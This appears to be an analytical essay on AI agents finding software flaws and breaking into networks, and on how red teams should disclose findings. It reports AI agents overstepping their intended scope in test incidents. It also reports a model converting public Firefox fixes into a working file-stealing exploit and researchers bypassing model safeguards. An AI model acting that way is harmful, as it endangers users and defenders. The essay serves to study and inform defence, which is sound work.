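Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, said in April that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026). This is plausible for an organisation like Mozilla, which brought in several engineering teams and treated the influx like an emergency when Anthropic sent it more than 100 bugs earlier in the year (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). But Holley worries about smaller projects. According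 to index.vn, he said that very large companies are moving thousands of engineers to repair work, while small projects may have access to the tools but too few people to deal with the results.

### The strain on cURL

cURL, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, shows what this looks like for a small team. For years it paid people who reported genuine security flaws. About 15% of reports used to be valid, but Happe and colleagues recount that the share fell to 5% in 2025 while the number of reports reached a record. Many described flaws that an AI model had made up. The project stopped paying on 1 February 2026, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by its founder, Daniel Stenberg.

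The reports then got much better, which created a different problem. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), they are now typically accurate, though much too long, and the project can't responsibly ignore them. There are also far more of them. In September 2025 the seven-person security team was receiving three or four a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). During one stretch in October 2026 it received about ten a day, roughly 20 times as many, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

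Writing a fix is usually quick, but deciding whether a report describes a real security problem takes hours or days. Good reports take longer than bad ones because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about how many people will work on a solution therefore matters more than it did when flaws were scarce.

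Stenberg gives a detailed breakdown of one batch in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). In early November a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent cURL 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team's initial verdict was as follows:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security importance | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

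One report was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner was good at finding mistakes but poor at judging whether they mattered. Nearly two weeks later, eleven of the reported bugs still needed fixing. But cURL has been heavily searched and yielded only minor flaws, which suggests that serious ones are getting harder to find there.

AI can help small teams when someone else checks its findings. Engineers at AISLE, a security firm, spent about a year examining cURL with AI tools, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group had found. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, praises them without reservation and credits the skilled people behind the tools. A red team could help defenders in the same way by checking its agent's findings and preparing tested fixes before it contacts a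 volunteer maintainer.

The pressure extends well beyond cURL. Happe and colleagues report that the CVE system, a public catalogue of known flaws, recorded more entries in March and April 2026 than in any earlier months since it began in 1999. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, attributed the rise in their own numbers to better reports. Each entry may be another update for a hospital to install, even if most of the flaws presumably existed already and the higher count doesn't mean software got worse.

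Overworked maintainers may also let new flaws in. Stenberg has seen a steep rise in code changes written with AI, some of which their contributors don't seem to understand. Happe and colleagues cite research on attackers who deliberately hide flaws in proposed fixes. By that research's estimate, such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated checks caught only about 62% of the attempts.

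### From a public fix to a working attack

Even before offensive agents arrived, attackers were exploiting flaws faster than defenders were fixing them. The security firm Mandiant calculated that the average time from the release of a fix to an attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. In 2024 Verizon estimated that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that the American government listed as under attack. The two estimates cover different sets of flaws, but the gap between them is large.

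Epoch AI's test attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each and show how little money and skill an attacker may now need. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it sends users the finished update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls this delay the "patch gap". Mozilla describes the security fixes in the published code as ordinary improvements, but a model can compare the old and new code and work out what was wrong.

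GLM-5.3 was given a version of Firefox and access to the public changes to the browser. It chose which flaws to exploit and built the attack itself, producing a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attack worked on all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to a Russian news item, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026).

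This weakens two parts of Shevlane and Dafoe's case for software. They knew that attackers could sometimes use defensive knowledge to attack, but here the fix supplied much of what the attacker needed. The Goldilocks zone has also grown, because someone who could never have understood Mozilla's code might now pay to have a model exploit it. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber suggest that this could happen at scale. EconoTimes reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that give users more control over a machine than they should have.

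Defenders can respond by delivering fixes faster. Firefox moved to a quicker release cycle in September, but the attack still worked on every version the researchers tried. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after they had spent about $100,000, which is 100 times the cost of one Firefox attack. Good defences therefore still make a big difference, though a stronger model might succeed against Chrome.

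### Whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway

Repairing a flaw that no attacker would ever have found prevents no attacks, and publishing the fix may reveal the flaw to attackers. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, and concluded that searching for flaws did little good.

Later estimates varied. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that other people discovered about 5.7% of them within a year. That same year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in browsers and other widely used software and put the figure at 15–20%. Both studies describe a time when people with different habits and hunches did most of the searching.

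Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made rediscovery more common. Stenberg receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools. He thinks others would probably have found the 45 problems that Anthropic's service sent him. As soon as cURL announces a set of fixes, researchers feed the fixes to their models to look for similar mistakes.

According to the Russian summary, the attacks in Epoch AI's experiment also relied on an unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again for each of the six versions. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The result shows that people who run the same model on the same code may well find the same flaw, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expected, but six successes by one model on nearly identical programs don't establish a general rediscovery rate.

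Different tools seem to find fewer of the same vulnerabilities. In May, Mythos found a single vulnerability in cURL. Other researchers then searched the same program, and a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE (2026) says it found. AISLE has a product to sell, and nobody has compared how much effort each search took. Still, one search with a very strong model left flaws for others to find.

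Criminals mostly have to use open-weight models, so a red team that searches with those models is more likely to find the flaws that criminals will find next. The strongest restricted model may find more flaws overall, but some of them would otherwise have stayed hidden for years.

### Illustration: one flaw and two organisations

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in a program that both a software firm and a hospital use, and the program's maker publishes a fix. Attackers need two days to turn the fix into an attack. The firm installs the fix in three days and the hospital in 60. If the agent had not found the flaw, attackers would have had a 10% chance of discovering it and using it secretly for 300 days, an average of 30 days of exposure.

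| | Software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Secret exposure avoided, on average | 30 days | 30 days |
| Exposure between the attack and the repair | 1 day | 58 days |
| Net result | 29 fewer days | 28 more days |

The firm gains if the chance of rediscovery is above about 0.3%. The hospital gains only if that chance is above about 19%, which is near the top of the estimates from 2017. If attackers needed 30 days to build the attack, the hospital would break even, so faster exploitation alone makes the search a loss for it. The hospital would gain slightly if it could install the fix in 30 days.

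The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that attackers exploit every flaw a fix reveals, since they ignore most of them. It may be optimistic in treating every day of exposure as equally dangerous. Attackers tend to save secret flaws for valuable targets, but anyone can use a public flaw against a local hospital. The hospital also had no say in whether others searched for the flaw or released the fix.

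### Finding flaws and breaking into networks

Mozilla did not need an agent that could break into a company to get the Firefox results, although they are sometimes taken as support for offensive agents in general. It had the source code, ran the models on its own machines and asked them for tests that triggered bugs. Mozilla generally judges how serious a bug is by looking at how the program crashes, without building a working exploit. It assumes that a determined attacker could exploit certain kinds of error, and fixes them. Most of the gain for defenders came from finding and fixing flaws, so a government could restrict autonomous intrusion without losing that gain.

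An autonomous intrusion can instead reveal a reused password, a forgotten server or a chain of small mistakes that exists only on one client's network, and it can show whether the client's staff would notice an attack. No update from Mozilla or Microsoft would fix these problems, but the client can often fix a weak password the same day. Rediscovery is also much less of a worry, because a competent intruder would probably find that password sooner or later. A hospital with old systems might therefore gain more from an intrusion test than from another hundred published flaws, if it has someone to act on the report.

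The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence from Firefox. Vendors' figures mostly describe what their agents found and at what cost, not whether clients suffered fewer break-ins afterwards. Autonomous intrusion also makes smaller victims profitable for attackers, which flaw-finding alone does not. A criminal who needs skilled people for several days will choose victims who can pay a large ransom. If an agent can do the same work for $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's unwatched network, a small clinic becomes worth attacking too.

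Happe and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, while defensive AI may restore the balance later. That seems right for organisations that are slow to install fixes and have few security staff. Mozilla's record suggests that defensive AI may already be restoring the balance for the largest software makers.

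## What to publish, what to withhold and whom to tell

When Anthropic found more than 100 bugs in Firefox early in 2026, it told Mozilla privately, so Mozilla could start fixing them before attackers found out. Private disclosure works for a single flaw because somebody owns the software and can fix it. A red team that builds an offensive agent also has to decide how much to reveal about what the agent can do, and whether to publish the agent itself, which will go on finding flaws after software makers have fixed the first ones. A score of 12 break-ins in 12 attempts helps clients and regulators judge the danger and is almost useless to a criminal, but a full record of one of those break-ins could teach a criminal how to repeat it.

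### The H5N1 papers

Biologists faced a similar choice in late 2011, when Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta and sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both teams, asked its biosecurity advisory board to read the papers before they were published.

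The board unanimously advised the journals to print the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Health officials needed some of those details for surveillance, so the government tried to design a system for sharing the full papers with people who had a legitimate reason to read them.

It never got such a system working. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in dozens of countries qualified, hold the details securely and answer for any leak. Under American law, research that scientists publish openly is largely exempt from export controls, but sending it to a chosen group of foreigners might require a licence. Officials who held the details might also have to release them under a freedom of information request. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people, many of them flu researchers, to Geneva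 to discuss the papers. Most concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing shortened versions at once.

The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The revisions made clearer that ferrets which caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board also gave more weight to the benefits for surveillance. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter that officials had designed the meeting to produce this outcome. Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he applied for under protest and received in April. Both papers were out by the end of June.

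The reversal is weak evidence that full publication was safe, because the board had no workable option between publishing everything and withholding the details. If officials had arranged a way to share the details before the papers arrived, the vote might have gone differently.

### Telling the maker first

Happe and colleagues describe a long argument between practitioners who wanted to publish software flaws openly, to force defenders to act, and makers who wanted a private warning and time to write a fix. Coordinated disclosure has been the compromise for decades. The finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline, so the maker can't simply ignore the report.

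Deadlines for publishing a flaw vary. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes on reports to many software makers, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, gives makers 90 days. If they meet that deadline, it waits another 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero allows only seven days. Anthropic also allows 90 days for flaws that its models find, and up to 45 more before it publishes the details. OpenAI's 2025 policy deliberately set no fixed deadline. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

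These deadlines suited people who found a few flaws at a time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic has people check serious findings before sending them to maintainers, which prevents some false alarms. For some of the flaws it couldn't yet describe publicly, it published cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes computed from its reports. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the report is public, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic had written the report by April.

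Fixed deadlines also work badly for a small team like cURL's, because if 45 reports arrive on the same day, all 45 deadlines expire together. The finder could instead agree on a pace with the project.

Waiting to publish a flaw's details after releasing its fix also protects users less now that a model can work out the flaw from the fix and build an attack within two days.

### An agent has no maker to warn

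Suppose a red team's new agent can break into most of the networks it tries. The team can report every previously unknown flaw the agent used, but the agent will still find other flaws, reused passwords and forgotten servers. No company can issue an update that stops it. After a 90-day disclosure period, the agent would be as dangerous as on the first day, or more so if someone had given it a newer model.

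The nearest equivalent to a software maker is the developer of the model inside the agent. Happe and Cito want researchers who bypass a model's safeguards to tell the developer and give it time to respond before publishing. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it is too late for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Happe and colleagues suggest that a maker should withhold the agent itself if it helps misuse significantly more than it helps defence. They acknowledge that this goes against the hacker tradition of publishing everything. The test is also hard for a maker to apply to its own work, because a firm that has spent a year on an agent will tend to see its benefits more clearly than its dangers.

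A firm that publishes only the finished program and withholds the source code still risks exposing its methods. Happe and colleagues point out that AI models can now convert a finished program back into readable code, and someone who can read the code can remove its safeguards. To keep its methods private, the firm therefore has to keep the program on its own servers.

### What researchers released

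The best evidence on what people who build agents choose to publish is Happe and Cito's audit of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. They found 35 by searching Scopus, an academic database, and 19 by following citations of two early papers, one of which was their own. They scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentioned misuse and whether it released its code. They took these points from the rules of security conferences and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 set of ethical principles for computing research. For most points, they rated whether the paper addressed the matter explicitly, partly or not at all. One author scored all the papers, two AI models scored them again, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

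In 31 papers (57%), the researchers recognised that someone could misuse the agent, but only eight papers (15%) reported a concrete measure against this, such as restricting access, disclosing a flaw or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Half of the papers released something an attacker could use directly, including six that printed offensive prompts without the full code. Yet in 91% of the papers, the researchers explained how they had protected their own experiments from accidents.

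Papers that released code or prompts were more likely to mention misuse than papers that didn't (70% against 44%), so awareness of the danger did not reliably lead researchers to withhold them. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of these papers reported telling the model's developer. Three other papers reported warning developers about dangerous abilities the researchers had seen. Only two papers noted that better models would make their own prototypes easier to abuse.

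The gap between recognising misuse and acting on it depends partly on how the papers are counted. Happe and Cito found no statement about code availability in 23 papers, and some of those teams may have withheld their code for safety. On the most generous count, 38 papers involved some precaution and 52 showed some awareness of the danger. The audit also covers only what teams wrote down, so it misses any private warnings to developers that they didn't mention.

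The audit covers research prototypes, so it isn't evidence about commercial red teams, which have different incentives. XBOW sells the use of its agent and so has a commercial reason to keep the code secret, whereas academics gain from letting others reproduce their work. Companies may therefore release less material that attackers can use or outsiders can check.

### The conferences' ethics rules

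Computer security researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, some of which now require authors to discuss ethics. Happe and Cito compare the 2026 rules of six: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and its European counterpart EuroS&P, ACM CCS and its Asian counterpart AsiaCCS, and NDSS. All six may reject a paper that deals with ethics inadequately, but their requirements differ.

| What authors must provide | Required by | Conditional or encouraged at |
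|---|---|---|
| A separate ethics section | USENIX Security, S&P | CCS, NDSS |
| An analysis of who is affected | USENIX Security | CCS |
| A comparison of benefits and harms | USENIX Security, EuroS&P, NDSS | S&P, CCS |
| Measures to reduce harm | USENIX Security | S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| A discussion of misuse | None | USENIX Security, CCS |
| Review by an ethics board | None | USENIX Security, S&P, CCS, NDSS |
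| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | None | USENIX Security, S&P, CCS, NDSS |

USENIX Security has the strictest ethics rules. Authors must list the measures they took against harm, or the risks they left in place, and explain why they went ahead. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS offer only a sentence or two of guidance, so authors have to guess what a good ethics statement contains.

Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will do much to prevent misuse, because an author can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it. Someone who tests an agent in a sealed laboratory usually needs no ethics review, and if the agent uses only known attacks, there is no new flaw to disclose. In their own checklist, they would ask authors to explain how better models might change the risks and how defenders can protect themselves. They would also recommend an ethics review whenever an agent reaches its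 target over the public internet. This recommendation would have covered AISI's July accident but not Irregular's, because Irregular's staff thought the network was sealed.

The threat of rejection works only on people who want to present at these conferences. An author can post a rejected paper online, and a company selling an agent may never submit a paper.

### The dispute over weaknesses in encryption

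In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital-signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither affected any system in production, so there was little reason for secrecy. Publication also let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that this is easy for a full attack like the one on HAWK, because anyone can run the code to see whether it works, but harder for a subtler result like the one on AES.

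Anthropic and OpenAI later found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet, and told the US government privately. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made such discoveries. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed the advice, although the NSA did not name the affected systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

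In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

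So far this resembles coordinated disclosure, except that every organisation has to replace its own encryption because no single maker can issue the fix. Officials could tell those organisations what to do without revealing the attack, because the replacement already existed. But a red team that warned the world about a powerful agent could offer only general advice, such as installing updates faster.

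The sharper disagreement is over whether the research should continue. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such work at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. VandeHei adds that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the work. Reuters' sources say the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind, and seeing any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

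Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that people should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, but she objects to slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people come to trust encryption because it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in encryption.

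Her argument seems right if rivals are close behind. One of Reuters' sources says that the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, Anthropic has given up almost two thirds of its lead. The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. This argument is stronger if the laboratories' security is poor.

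Goldwasser's reasoning applies less well to offensive agents. Researchers who learn that an encryption scheme is weak can warn everyone who uses it, but a stronger agent mainly helps the organisations that run it against their own systems and act on the results.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian also thinks a pause will fail, because foreign companies will do the research instead. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects to the secrecy, since the government won't say which encryption is affected and the experts who could explain are staying quiet. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants the government to speak through NIST, which sets civilian standards, rather than the NSA. His preference for NIST is reasonable, because the NSA's work includes breaking codes, and if it saw every weakness first, it might be tempted to use some of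 them. It kept the flaw behind WannaCry secret for years.

Security clearances would settle who may read the findings, which officials failed to do for the H5N1 papers. But they would work badly in a field with experts all over the world. One of Reuters' sources says some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

### What a red team could publish about its agent

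Much of what the public needs to know about a commercial agent would be of little use to a criminal. The more dangerous details could go to whoever can act on them.

| Information | Who could receive it |
|---|---|
| Overall test results, safeguards and incidents | The public |
| Everything the agent found on a client's network | The client |
| An unknown flaw in someone else's software | The maker of the software |
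| A way round a model's safeguards | The model's developer |
| The agent's prompts and complete records of its runs | A government testing institute |

**Test results** should include the model, the number of attempts, the failures, the cost and any help from people. The conditions matter as much as the score. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 would have been misleading if AISI hadn't also reported the set-up error and the lack of defenders. A firm can publish results like these without releasing the capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced Astra's "critical" rating while initially limiting the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Criminals can learn from even a bare score that an approach works, just as readers of the H5N1 papers learned that the virus could spread between mammals. But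 vendors already advertise what their agents can do, so one more score would add little to what criminals know.

**Safeguards** are harder to describe safely, because the details could help an attacker evade them. A firm could report that it blocks traffic to addresses outside the agreed scope, and how often its agent got past the block in tests, without publishing the blocking rules.

**Incident reports** are useful mainly to other testers. In its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Victims should be told first. A prompt public notice from the tester would then let other firms check their own networks, which the staggered announcements about Irregular's tests did not do.

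If a red team finds a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, the client might prefer to keep it secret for fear of drawing attention to its own systems. That would leave every other user of the software exposed. The contract should therefore let the red team report such flaws to the maker without naming the client.

AISI or its American counterpart, CAISI, would be a better recipient for the complete records than an agency like the NSA that breaks into systems itself. The firm and the recipient should settle the legal questions in advance, including export controls and freedom of information, because these were part of the reason the plan for sharing the H5N1 papers failed. The firm could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, so that it couldn't quietly alter them before an investigation.

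The institute's staff could test the agent on the firm's own servers without taking a copy, as customers with structured access already do with restricted models, and then publish their own results. Officials had no such option with H5N1, because anyone who read the withheld details would have known how to make the virus.
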